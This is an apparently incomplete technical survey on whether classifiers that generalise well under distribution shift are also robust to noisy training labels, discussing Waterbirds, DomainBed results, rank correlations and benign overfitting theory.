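# Does better generalisation bring robustness to noisy training data?

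## What is being compared: accuracy under shift and tolerance of corrupted training data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into species or tissue samples into healthy and cancerous. In supervised learning, engineers collect labelled examples and adjust a model's parameters until its answers match the labels. Two problems are common: the inputs in use may differ from those in the training set, and some of the training labels may be false. Researchers use the word "robustness" for success against either problem, which makes it easy to assume that a model that handles one well will also handle the other well.

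### A bird classifier and its background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds that illustrates most of these ideas. They placed photographed birds on new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

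The water behind the bird is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in test data where the link between bird and background is broken. A nuisance feature, such as the grain of the photograph, carries no information about the true label.

Write D for the source of the training images and D′ for some other source. The risk of a model f on D is its average loss on fresh examples,

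R(f; D) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D,

where x is an image, y its true label and ℓ a penalty for a bad answer. This is the in-distribution (ID) risk, and R(f; D′) is the out-of-distribution (OOD) risk. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is simply the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. A shift benchmark, such as WILDS or DomainBed, is a test suite that measures OOD accuracy.

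Nobody can minimise R(f; D) directly, because only a sample from D is available. The standard substitute is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples. A large neural network can often interpolate the training data, meaning that it fits every label, including any wrong ones, and brings the average loss close to zero.

When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds by ERM, it classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3% accuracy on fresh images from the same source. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, was 60.0%. If the test set shifted to contain only that group, accuracy would therefore fall from about 97% to 60%. Sagawa and colleagues did not flip any labels to get this result, although Waterbirds seems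 to contain some labelling errors, since *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also gives results for a version with corrected labels.

### Ways to corrupt a training set

The noise rate, η, is the share of training labels that are wrong. It does not specify which labels are wrong. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) set out the usual definitions in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. Under uniform (or symmetric) flips among K classes, a label stays the same with probability 1 − η and changes to each of the other classes with probability η/(K − 1). Random data-entry errors come close to this.

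Under class-dependent flips, the chance of an error depends on the true class. For example, if a labelling form defaults to "landbird" and sometimes fails to save a change, some waterbirds will be labelled as landbirds, but never the reverse. Such noise is described by a K × K table, where K is the number of classes. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this table the transition matrix. Its entry T(i, j) is the probability that an example of class i is given label j.

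Most real mistakes also depend on the example. A duck half hidden in reeds is mislabelled more often than a duck on open water. Islam and colleagues deliberately produced such errors by degrading images step by step and letting a pool of classifiers label the results. As the contrast drops, a dog loses the detail of its fur and snout and can look like a cat, and a handwritten 4 whose open top fills in can look like a 9. Two well-known methods for noisy data, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on these labels in ways they did not at comparable noise rates when the errors came from unreliable labellers. So two datasets with the same η can differ a good deal in difficulty.

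Example-dependent errors also arise without being introduced deliberately. In iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, annotators labelled whole video sequences. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that many frames are therefore labelled with an animal that had already left the picture.

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to cause a particular failure. The attacker may alter labels, images or both, and can pick the examples where a change does the most damage. Arguments for robustness that rely on errors averaging out therefore don't apply to poisoning.

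All four kinds act on the training data. Two other properties, also called robustness, concern only test inputs. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 perturbations, such as blur and fog, to the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Adversarial inputs are test images that someone has altered slightly to make a trained model misclassify them. In both cases the training labels are unchanged. Islam and colleagues also use blur, but they use it to generate wrong training labels, which creates a different problem.

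### A score for a model, a property of a procedure

A training procedure A consists of an architecture, starting weights, an objective and a stopping rule. Given a dataset S, it returns a model A(S). A shift benchmark scores that finished model, so anyone with the weights can run it on a new test set without retraining. Noise robustness depends on R(A(S_η); D), where S_η is the dataset after a share η of its labels has been corrupted. Measuring it requires a new training run for each noise rate of interest.

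Suppose one training procedure stops after a few passes through the bird photographs and another continues until it has fitted every label. With clean training data, the two models might score the same on both ordinary and shifted test images. If both are retrained with 30% of the labels flipped, the second will memorise about 1,400 wrong labels. The first may avoid memorising many of them, a difference that could not be predicted from the clean models' scores.

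Experiments on noise robustness corrupt the data before training. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026), for instance, adds the same kind of noise at the same rate to the training and validation labels and leaves the test labels clean. Engineers use validation labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training, so a clean validation set would give the procedure help that a user with a noisy dataset may not have.

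The two problems are formally related. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) treats noisy labels as a shift between training and test data in which the inputs stay the same but the label probabilities for a given input change. In a typical shift benchmark, the inputs change but the correct labels do not, so a duck is still a waterbird whatever the background. A method can therefore handle new backgrounds well and still have no defence against training images of ducks labelled "landbird".

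### Why random flips can be harmless

Take one photograph, and let p be the probability that its true label is "waterbird". For a clear picture p is near 0 or 1; for a distant silhouette it might be 0.6. Now flip labels at random at rate η. The observed label reads "waterbird" if the bird is a waterbird and its label survived, or if it is a landbird and its label flipped. The probability of that is

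p̃ = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½).

When η is below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2η is positive, so p̃ lies on the same side of one half as p. At η = 0.3, the silhouette's 0.6 becomes 0.54, and a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66. The best possible classifier predicts "waterbird" exactly when the probability exceeds one half, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones.

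Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, prove a more general version, in which the flip rate may depend on both the image and the class. For uniform flips at rate η, they also show that a model that errs on a share R of clean test examples disagrees with noisy test labels on a share η + (1 − 2η)R. With 30% label noise, two models with clean error rates of 5% and 10% would have measured error rates of 32% and 34%, so the gap would shrink from five percentage points to two, but the better model would still rank first.

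Tolerance grows with the number of classes, K, because the errors spread over more wrong answers. For unambiguous images, the correct label remains the most common one until the noise rate η reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a small network on handwritten digits, and its accuracy held up until the noise approached that limit, then collapsed.

The guarantee depends heavily on the errors being evenly spread. Suppose 30% of waterbirds are mislabelled "landbird" and no landbirds are mislabelled. The silhouette with p = 0.6 now carries the label "waterbird" with probability 0.42, so the best classifier for the observed labels calls it a landbird, even though it is more likely to be a waterbird. Zhu and colleagues prove that evenly spread errors are the only kind that is safe for every possible task. If the true labels are never ambiguous, it is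 enough for each image's correct label to be more likely than any other single label.

Example-dependent noise can violate even that condition for some images, and more data then reinforces the wrong label. Such images may be rarer than the noise rate suggests. In one set of human labels for CIFAR-10, 40.21% are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that the best guess from the noisy labels is wrong for no more than about 4% of the images.

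### What finite data and flexible models change

So far the argument has been about the best classifier that unlimited data could reveal. For ERM on a finite noisy dataset, Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected error exceeds the best possible error by at most about

ε + (1/κ)√(V/n),

leaving out constants and logarithms and assuming that the model family contains the best classifier for the noisy labels. Here κ measures how much of the label signal survives the noise, ε is the share of images where less than that survives, and V measures the flexibility of the model family. For uniform flips between two classes, κ is 1 − 2η and ε is zero. At η = 0.3 that makes κ equal to 0.4, and keeping the bound where it was on clean data takes about six times as many examples (1/0.4² = 6.25).

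Many users could accept that. The larger problem is that if a network can fit every possible labelling of its n training images, V is at least n and the bound guarantees nothing. Zhu and colleagues saw this in practice on CIFAR images. When they trained all of a ResNet-50, a common image network, on noisy labels, its accuracy fell steadily as the noise rose. Accuracy barely changed when they trained only a linear classifier on top of already trained features.

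The nearest-neighbour rule is a simple example of this mechanism. It labels a new photograph by copying the label of the most similar training photograph, so it always interpolates the training data. If that neighbour shows the same kind of bird, the copied label is wrong with probability η, so 30% noise in the training set produces roughly 30% error on clean test images. A majority vote among 25 such neighbours would be wrong only about 2% of the time. Cannings and colleagues show that noise has a modest effect on this voting rule when the number of voters grows with the dataset, and they note that earlier reports of poor performance used few voters.

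Simple models are not always safe from wrong labels. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that draws a straight boundary using the estimated average and frequency of each class, can stay wrong however much data it gets. Cannings and colleagues simulated two classes that made up 90% and 10% of the data and flipped 30% of the labels. The rare class then appears to make up 34% of the data, so the method puts the boundary in the wrong place. As the sample grew, voting among neighbours and support vector machines, another standard method, came close to the best achievable error on the same data.

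Label noise also obscures rare cases, and here it begins to interact with shift. If 30% of the labels in Waterbirds are flipped, about 39 of the 56 waterbirds on land keep the correct label, while about 300 of every 1,000 landbirds on land are mislabelled "waterbird". The few photographs from which the network could have learned to ignore the background are then far outnumbered by errors. Qiao and Low (2024) reach a matching result in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, where their finite-sample analysis shows that label noise worsens the effect of spurious correlations on ERM.

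### Why people expect one to bring the other

Much of the optimism goes back to a pattern that Miller and colleagues documented, now known as accuracy on the line. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to large neural networks, measured each on an ID and an OOD test set, and plotted one accuracy against the other. When they stretched the ends of the accuracy scale, the points fell close to a straight line. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a later test set collected by closely repeating the original process, the line accounted for 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%.

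Camelyon17 was an exception. Its task is to find tumours in tissue samples from a hospital absent from the training data, and models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on those samples. Some artificial perturbations of CIFAR-10 also broke the pattern. Where the pattern held, changing the training settings, training for less time or using a smaller dataset moved models along the line and rarely off it. If a smaller dataset only moves models down the same line, perhaps a partly wrong dataset does too, and the best models remain the best.

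*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives a second reason to hope that better generalisation brings robustness to noisy labels. It compared 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test sources, with over 100,000 models in all. The shifts included spurious correlations, scarce subgroups and attributes missing from the training data, singly and in combination. A method that helped against one shift tended to help against the others, even if it was designed for only one. Most of the specialised methods did not help much, while pretraining and routine changes to the training images, such as random colour changes, did better. If gains carry over between such different shifts, it is natural to guess that they also carry over to noisy labels.

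A theorem seems to point the same way. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, call a learning algorithm robust if the space of labelled examples divides into K regions such that any example in the same region as a training example has a loss within ε of that training example's loss. For such an algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ, average training loss and expected test loss differ by at most

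ε + M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n),

where M is the largest possible loss. They also prove that a weaker form of the property is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation. It sounds like just the link in question, but in the theorem the training and test examples come from the same source. With flipped labels in the training set, the bound applies to error on equally noisy test labels. By the formula of Cannings and colleagues, that error cannot fall below η, while a model that interpolates has a training error of zero. The gap is then at least η. A procedure that fits wrong labels therefore cannot be robust in Xu and Mannor's sense with a small K and a small ε, however robust it was on clean data.

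The experiments have a similar limit, because neither group corrupted any training labels. Jeon and colleagues changed which images were in the training set but not their labels. Miller and colleagues varied architecture, settings, dataset size and training time. iWildCam already contained mislabelled frames, but these were the same for every model, and Miller and colleagues filtered out doubtful frames only for evaluation. Both studies compare models that learn from the same labels, and neither tests whether the models' ranking changes when the labels get worse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) did add label noise, and found that the line can then slope the other way.

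## How the two rankings are measured, and a case in which they reverse

To test whether incorrect labels change how a set of methods ranks, an experimenter starts with a dataset whose labels are nearly all correct and flips a share of the training labels, say 10% and then 25%. The experimenter retrains every method on each version and ranks the methods at each noise rate by their scores on clean test labels.

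All the methods should be trained on the same flipped labels, since otherwise one may get an easier set. Settings such as the learning rate and stopping time need to be tuned again at each noise rate, because a stopping time that suits clean labels may be far too late for noisy ones. Repeated runs with new random seeds show how large a gap between methods could arise by chance.

The stated rate also needs checking. *TabICLv2* (2026), which introduces a neural network for tables of data, describes a test that replaced up to 50% of the training labels with random ones. The tasks had two classes, so about half of the random labels were correct, and the noise rate η never got much above 25%.

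### Five methods and three scores

Qiao and Low ran this protocol on real images, using the DomainBed code. They divided the training data into "environments", meaning subsets collected or composed differently, and compared five methods:

- ERM serves as the baseline, here with equal numbers of examples from each environment.
- Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels.
- GroupDRO, a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), concentrates on whichever environment has the highest loss.
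- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features on which one classifier is the best choice in every environment at once.
- V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) penalises differences in loss between environments.

One of their datasets, Waterbirds+, splits the Waterbirds photographs into two environments. Both contain the common pairings of bird and background, but one has a third of the rare pairings and the other has two thirds. The score is worst-group accuracy, so even the clean-label column measures performance under shift.

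Let a(η) be a method's accuracy after training at noise rate η. We can score its tolerance of noise by its accuracy, a(η), the points lost, a(0) − a(η), or the share of clean accuracy kept, a(η)/a(0). The following figures are for Waterbirds+ with 10% noise.

| Method | Clean labels | 10% noise | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 82.6 | 65.6 | 17.0 | 79.4% |
| ERM | 81.5 | 64.6 | 16.9 | 79.3% |
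| Mixup | 79.8 | 61.8 | 18.0 | 77.4% |
| IRM | 78.5 | 63.3 | 15.2 | 80.6% |
| V-REx | 78.3 | 66.6 | 11.7 | 85.1% |

V-REx ranks first and Mixup last on all three scores, but the order of the other three methods changes. By accuracy after noise, the order is GroupDRO, ERM, IRM. By points lost, it is reversed to IRM, ERM, GroupDRO, and by share kept, it is IRM, GroupDRO, ERM. IRM is therefore the second most robust of the five methods by points lost or share kept, but the second least robust by accuracy after noise.

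Points lost is the most misleading of the three measures when the question is whether good clean performance brings robustness. Suppose that several methods all end up at 60% accuracy after noise. The method with the highest clean accuracy has lost the most points, because clean accuracy is part of the score, yet a user with noisy data would have no reason to prefer any of the others. Even if clean and noisy accuracy were unrelated and equally spread out, clean accuracy would have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with points lost. A researcher could conclude from this arithmetic alone that the best methods are the most fragile. Share kept has a similar problem because it divides by clean accuracy.

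The share of clean accuracy a method keeps also makes failed methods look better than they are. On the original Waterbirds with 25% noise, all five methods have worst-group accuracies between 46.8% and 50.4%, about the same as random guessing, yet each keeps more than half of its clean accuracy. Accuracy after noise is the better score for ranking, because it is what someone with a noisy dataset will get.

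### The near-reversal on Waterbirds

Qiao and Low treated the four combinations of bird and background in the original Waterbirds dataset as four environments, so every method had access to the group labels. That partly explains why ERM reaches 86.7% on the worst group here, compared with 60.0% in the experiment by Sagawa and colleagues. The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy and rank, and d, the difference between its two ranks.

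| Method | Clean labels | Rank | 10% noise | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 88.0 | 1 | 56.9 | 5 | 16 |
| V-REx | 87.4 | 2 | 59.2 | 3 | 1 |
| IRM | 87.0 | 3 | 58.8 | 4 | 1 |
| ERM | 86.7 | 4 | 61.4 | 2 | 4 |
| GroupDRO | 84.9 | 5 | 61.9 | 1 | 16 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement between two orderings of n items. It is 1 when they match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties the formula is

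ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here Σd² is 38 and n is 5, so ρ = 1 − 228/120 = −0.9. Swapping V-REx and IRM in one of the rankings would make the reversal complete. A reader who chose Mixup for its clean score would get the worst of the five methods for data with 10% label noise.

The other three image datasets of this type show nothing so dramatic. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and blond men are rare, and CelebA+ divides it into two environments in the same way as Waterbirds+. On Waterbirds+, CelebA and CelebA+ the squared differences happen to add up to 22 each time, which gives a correlation of −0.1. (Qiao and Low's appendix attaches three of the CelebA rows to different methods than their main table does. Each clean score keeps the same noisy partner, so the correlation doesn't change, but it's unclear which method earned which row.)

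### How much the example can bear

Five methods can finish in 120 orders. One of these completely reverses the clean ranking, and four more are one neighbouring swap away from that reversal, so a correlation of −0.9 or lower turns up by chance in 5 cases out of 120, or about 4%. The Waterbirds result is less impressive than it would be alone because it is the most extreme of four, and the chance that at least one of four unrelated comparisons comes out that low is about 16%. The average of the four correlations is −0.3. For unrelated rankings, such an average has a standard deviation of 0.25, and somewhat more here because the datasets come in pairs that share their images. The four correlations together are therefore weak evidence of any reversal, and also weak evidence that the clean ranking carries over.

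The error bars weaken only part of the Waterbirds result. Qiao and Low ran three trials per method, and on clean labels V-REx, IRM and ERM lie within 0.7 points of each other, with standard errors of 0.6 to 1.4, so their order means very little. But Mixup led GroupDRO by 3.1 points on clean labels and trailed it by 5.0 points with noise. Each gap is around four standard errors. If those two keep their places, the correlation between the two rankings stays between −0.6 and −1 however the middle three are ordered.

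At 25% noise, however, Mixup is first again and the correlation with the clean ranking is +0.3. Because every method performs close to chance at that level, this correlation is as unreliable as the negative one.

The tuning is a further weakness. Each trial covered 20 combinations of settings, and GroupDRO's clean score was well below what others have obtained with it on Waterbirds. Qiao and Low themselves conclude that the search was far from complete. A few more good settings for GroupDRO could have moved it from last place on clean labels to first, which would have removed the reversal. Qiao and Low also chose each model by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set in which land and water backgrounds are equally common for each kind of bird. The test set is balanced in the same way, but the training set is not. Someone who has only the training data can't choose models this way, and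 doing so may favour methods whose results vary a lot between settings, because it selects their lucky results.

The size of the drops is also odd. On CelebA, which has more than 160,000 training images, ERM's average accuracy over the whole test set falls from 93.5% to 67.2% at 10% noise and to 52.3% at 25%. The other four methods score within a point of these figures. Random flips in the training labels alone should not lower a pretrained network's accuracy that much. The reported figures are close to what we would expect if the test labels had also been flipped, once for each of the four environments. Four rounds of flips at 10% leave 29.5% of labels wrong, so a model with a true accuracy of 93.5% would score 67.8%. At 25% noise, it would score 52.7%. For CelebA+, which has two environments, the same calculation gives 76.8% and 60.5%, and Qiao and Low report 76.2% and 60.3%.

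This is a guess from the numbers, and Qiao and Low describe adding noise only to the training environments. If the guess is right, the methods keep their expected order, by the formula of Cannings and colleagues, but every gap due to real differences between models shrinks to about 41% of its size on the four-environment datasets at 10% noise, and to about 6% at 25%. The methods would then be much more likely to change order by chance. The Waterbirds example illustrates well how to compare two rankings, but it is weak evidence for any claim about Mixup or GroupDRO.

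The two rankings agree more closely when more methods are compared, and on other kinds of data. Qiao and Low tested four additional algorithms on Waterbirds+, and with all nine the correlation at 10% noise rises from −0.1 to +0.45. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from V-REx, which moves from eighth to first. Without it, the correlation is 0.88. CivilComments is a dataset for detecting toxic comments, with groups that depend on whether a comment mentions Black identity. The four methods that can handle text have a correlation of 0.8 on it between clean labels and 10% noise. On the two-environment version of the dataset the correlation is 1.0, with GroupDRO first and IRM last in both rankings.

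### Whole new domains

In all of these datasets, the test data contains the same groups as the training data but in different proportions. Qiao and Low also used four datasets in which the test images come from a domain that is absent from training. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, VLCS combines four older photo collections, OfficeHome contains images of household and office objects in four styles, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from four camera locations. They used each domain in turn as the test set. The figures below are average accuracies at 10% and 25% label noise.

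| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 83.6 → 75.2 | 75.5 → 71.9 | 63.9 → 57.5 | 53.2 → 51.3 |
| ERM | 82.0 → 74.5 | 75.0 → 71.9 | 62.2 → 54.9 | 52.1 → 48.5 |
| GroupDRO | 82.4 → 74.7 | 75.1 → 71.2 | 61.3 → 54.1 | 51.8 → 50.6 |
| V-REx | 81.4 → 73.5 | 75.0 → 71.8 | 60.6 → 53.0 | 48.3 → 48.9 |
| IRM | 80.4 → 71.0 | 74.6 → 70.3 | 61.2 → 53.9 | 48.3 → 44.4 |

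The test labels here must have been clean. When photographs are the test domain in PACS, all five methods score between 87% and 91% after training with 25% label noise, which could not happen if a quarter of the test labels were wrong.

Noise hurts the methods about equally. On OfficeHome, each loses between 6.4 and 7.6 points when the noise rate rises from 10% to 25%. Mixup ranks first or ties for first in all eight columns of results, and ERM is never far behind except on TerraIncognita at the higher rate. On PACS and OfficeHome, the five methods rank in the same order at both rates. IRM and V-REx resist noise in theory and on a synthetic dataset of coloured digits, but they did not outperform ERM in most of these comparisons. Qiao and Low chose the models using a fifth of the test data, which inflates the absolute accuracies of all the methods.

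The table has no column for clean labels. It shows that the order is fairly stable once some noise is present, but we can't tell from it whether the first 10% of noise had already changed the order.

Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) supply that column for two of the four datasets in *Noise-Aware Generalization*. They compared ordinary training (ERM) with SAGM, which favours parameters around which the loss is flat, and with ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of ERM. Their label flips are class-dependent and follow a list of plausible confusions, such as bobcat to coyote or keyboard to laptop.

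On OfficeHome, the ranking under shift was the same with clean labels, 20% noise and 40% noise. ERM++ came first, SAGM second and ERM third, though the gap between the first two shrank from 2.6 points to 0.3. On TerraIncognita, the order with clean labels was SAGM (51.3%), ERM++ (47.5%) and ERM (46.3%). At 40% noise, ERM moved from last to first, and the order was ERM (33.8%), SAGM (30.9%) and ERM++ (30.6%). The rank correlation between these two orders is −0.5. With three methods, half of all possible orders give a correlation that low or lower, and the results have no error bars, so this is at most a hint of a reversal.

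These results also separate noise robustness from accuracy under shift, whereas the worst-group scores on Waterbirds combine the two. Wang and colleagues report ID accuracy too, and at 40% noise on TerraIncognita it is 56.4% for SAGM, 56.1% for ERM++ and 53.0% for ERM. The methods ranked in the same order under shift with clean labels. The two rankings also match on OfficeHome. So in the one case where ERM overtook the other methods, it did so only at unfamiliar camera locations and was still the least accurate of the three at familiar ones.

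### Tables instead of images

Recent work on tabular data mostly finds that the model that is most accurate with clean training data is also most accurate with noisy training data. These studies measure accuracy with no shift between training and test data, so they don't show whether models that generalise better under such a shift are also more robust to noise. In the label-replacement test mentioned above, *TabICLv2* and another pretrained network withstood random labels better than methods based on decision trees, the traditional choice for such data. The test used six datasets, picked because their original labels seemed especially clean.

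*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) compares a standard tabular network with a variant whose layers all share the same weights. With 20% label noise, the standard network is more accurate on all ten datasets tested, but the size of its lead is much less stable. The lead falls from 31 points to 19 on one dataset and rises from 3 points to 6.5 on another.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is broader, with 49 datasets and eight kinds of attack or distortion. TabPFN, a pretrained network, beats the tree-based XGBoost by 2.6 points on clean data. It stays ahead on average under all eight, by 1.4 to 4.6 points, though in one case the confidence interval includes zero. However, a comparison of two methods has only two possible rankings, and in these pairs one method is clearly ahead from the start. Rankings are much more likely to change among methods that are a point apart.

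### The same noise rate, a different winner

The experiments with several image methods flipped labels at random or by class. Islam and colleagues ranked methods twice on CIFAR-10 under label errors that depended on the example. The labels came from their pool of classifiers labelling degraded images in one ranking and from unreliable classifiers labelling clear images in the other, at similar noise rates. In both, the methods trained on the original, clear images with these labels and were tested against clean labels.

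The comparison is between ERM and two methods designed for noisy labels. Co-Teaching trains two networks side by side, and each selects the examples it fits most easily for the other to train on, on the assumption that wrong labels are harder to fit. DivideMix uses the loss on each example to sort the data into probably clean and probably mislabelled sets. It discards the labels of the probably mislabelled examples but still learns from their images.

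| Source of the wrong labels | Noise rate | ERM | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable labellers | 10.8% | 84.4 | 85.6 | 69.2 |
| Light frost over the image | 10.1% | 85.0 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| Unreliable labellers | 19.4% | 79.1 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| Moderate snow over the image | 19.4% | 78.9 | 84.3 | 67.6 |
| Unreliable labellers | 47.8% | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |

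Up to about 20% noise, the source of the errors doesn't change how the methods rank. Near 48% it does, with Co-Teaching 2.5 points ahead of ERM when the errors come from bad labellers and 16.3 points behind when they come from lost contrast. Replacing low contrast with strong visual noise gives nearly the same result, with 60.6% for ERM and 44.9% for Co-Teaching.

Islam and colleagues attribute this to how the wrong labels are distributed across classes. Under severe loss of contrast, images of many different things are labelled "cat". That label's share rises by 19 percentage points, and only 26% of the images that carry it show cats. With unreliable labellers, the largest increase is just 8 points, for "truck". Wrong labels concentrated in one class form a pattern that a network can learn early, so a low loss no longer indicates that a label is correct.

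They also suggest that the wrong labels become easy to fit because they match the degraded images. That can't be the whole explanation, since Co-Teaching fails even when it trains on the clear images. Training on the degraded images as well cuts its accuracy from 42.8% to 22.1% in the low-contrast case, but makes almost no difference in the visual-noise case. Removing every image on which the classifiers disagreed before the degradation still leaves Co-Teaching behind ERM on the low-contrast labels, at 47.3% against 57.2%.

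The benchmark covers only three methods on one dataset, with three runs each, and DivideMix is so far behind ERM even at 11% noise that its settings may have been poor. The benchmark gives no accuracies for clean labels, so it can't show directly whether the clean ranking survives. But ERM and Co-Teaching rank in opposite orders under the two sources of error at almost the same noise rate, so their order on clean labels can't match both.

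## Memorised wrong labels

Suppose a photograph of a duck is labelled "landbird". The duck's bill and webbed feet look like those of the correctly labelled ducks, so a model can't use them to fit the wrong label without misclassifying the other ducks. To reach zero training error, it has to use something specific to this photograph, such as its pattern of grain. Grain is a nuisance feature, but photographs contain a lot of it, and no two have the same pattern.

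A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "waterbird" if the total, called the score, is positive. Suppose there are k nuisance features that vary independently around zero with standard deviation s. Training can fit the mislabelled duck by subtracting α times the duck's own nuisance pattern from the weights. This lowers the duck's score by about αks², because all k terms of the change have the same sign. For any other photograph, the terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so the score changes by only about αs²√k. With 10,000 nuisance features, memorising the duck's label changes the duck's score about 100 times as much as it changes the score of a typical other photograph.

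### Benign overfitting

A model can therefore fit noisy labels exactly and still keep its ID accuracy, which researchers call benign overfitting. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) credit Zhang and colleagues (2017) with observing that large networks can memorise many wrong labels without a higher test error, and Bartlett and colleagues (2020) with studying and naming the effect.

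The cancellation works only if there are enough dimensions or parameters relative to the number of training examples. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all results on benign overfitting in neural networks assume data with far more dimensions than examples. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, found that a ResNet overfitted harmlessly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In their analysis, memorised labels can start to do harm once the number of parameters is not much larger than the number of training examples. The nearest-neighbour rule gets no cancellation because it copies each wrong label to everything nearby.

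### What a shift does to the cancellation

The nuisance terms cancel because they vary around the same average as in training. For example, a model might have 100 nuisance features with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and a clear photograph of a waterbird might get a score of 1 from the bill and feet. If each nuisance feature has a standard deviation of 0.3, their weighted sum also has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the model misclassifies fewer than one in 2,000 such photographs.

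Suppose a new camera moves every nuisance feature by 0.1, a third of its usual spread, in the direction opposite to its weight. Each feature lowers the score by only 0.01, but the hundred changes add up to 1. The average score of these waterbirds falls to zero, and the model gets half of them wrong. Landbirds' scores also fall, but this doesn't harm their predictions. The damage depends heavily on the direction of the shift. If the camera had moved each feature by 0.1 up or down at random, the total change would typically have been about 0.1, and very few predictions would have changed.

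Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. They assume that the shift leaves the true signal alone and moves the nuisance features independently, with random variation of at most about σ around the average movement. Let k now be the number of nuisance features with non-zero weights. The theorem has three conditions:

- Every one of these k weights has a size between τ and M, so none is negligible and none is huge.
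- On average, giving larger weights more influence, the shift moves the features by at least γ against the sign of their weights.
- No image that the model puts in the positive class has a score above τγk, which is the smallest average drop in score that the other two conditions guarantee.

If C is the highest such score, the probability that the shift turns a positive prediction into a negative one is at least

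1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)).

With τ = 0.1, M = 0.2, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, each nuisance feature lowers the score by at least 0.05 on average, so the theorem applies once there are 20 of them. With 25 features, the average drop is at least 1.25 and the lower bound on the error is about 3%. With 100, the drop is at least 5 and the bound is about 86%. The bound is very loose near the 20-feature threshold. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, a direct calculation gives an error of at least 60% with 25 features and 98% with 100, so the true error rises much less steeply than the bound.

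Label noise affects this formula only through the weights, and that step of the argument is less complete. Sanyal and colleagues show that, under a condition on the noise, the interpolating model with the smallest overall weights has at least one large nuisance weight. But the theorem needs every non-zero nuisance weight to be at least τ. A model that spreads its memorised labels over thousands of features could have one fairly large weight and many tiny ones, which would make the bound useless.

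### More data, lower OOD accuracy

They therefore checked the link by simulation. Their data had 300 features, only one of which carried the signal, and they flipped 20% of the training labels. They trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero.

As the noisy dataset grew, in-distribution accuracy rose but out-of-distribution accuracy fell, whereas both rose with clean labels. At a fixed noise rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels (60 among 300 examples, 600 among 3,000), and the model fitted these labels by using more nuisance features with larger weights. Qiao and Low, analysing methods that penalise unstable features, found instead that more data helps.

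The simulation's weak point is its shift, which Sanyal and colleagues chose after training. They moved each nuisance feature by 0.25 against the sign of the weight that the model had learned for it. For a linear model, no other change of that size to the nuisance features lowers the score more. Each model therefore faced a shift designed against it, whereas a new hospital or camera is the same for every model.

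They also varied the angle between the shift and this worst direction. ID and OOD accuracy moved in opposite directions when the angle was below 45°, and the usual positive relation returned as the angle approached 90°. They argue that a shift is very unlikely to be exactly at right angles to the weights, and that a slight tilt is enough for the theorem to apply. Even if so, with 299 nuisance features a randomly chosen direction typically lies within a few degrees of 90°, where their own simulation shows no reversal.

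*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves a more optimistic result for linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well after the inputs shift, provided that the variation in the new inputs has a suitable structure. A shift is dangerous when it moves many nuisance features against their weights at once, and in practice something has to cause such a shift.

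### Coloured digits and satellite images

A spurious feature can be such a cause, and Sanyal and colleagues built one into both of their image experiments.

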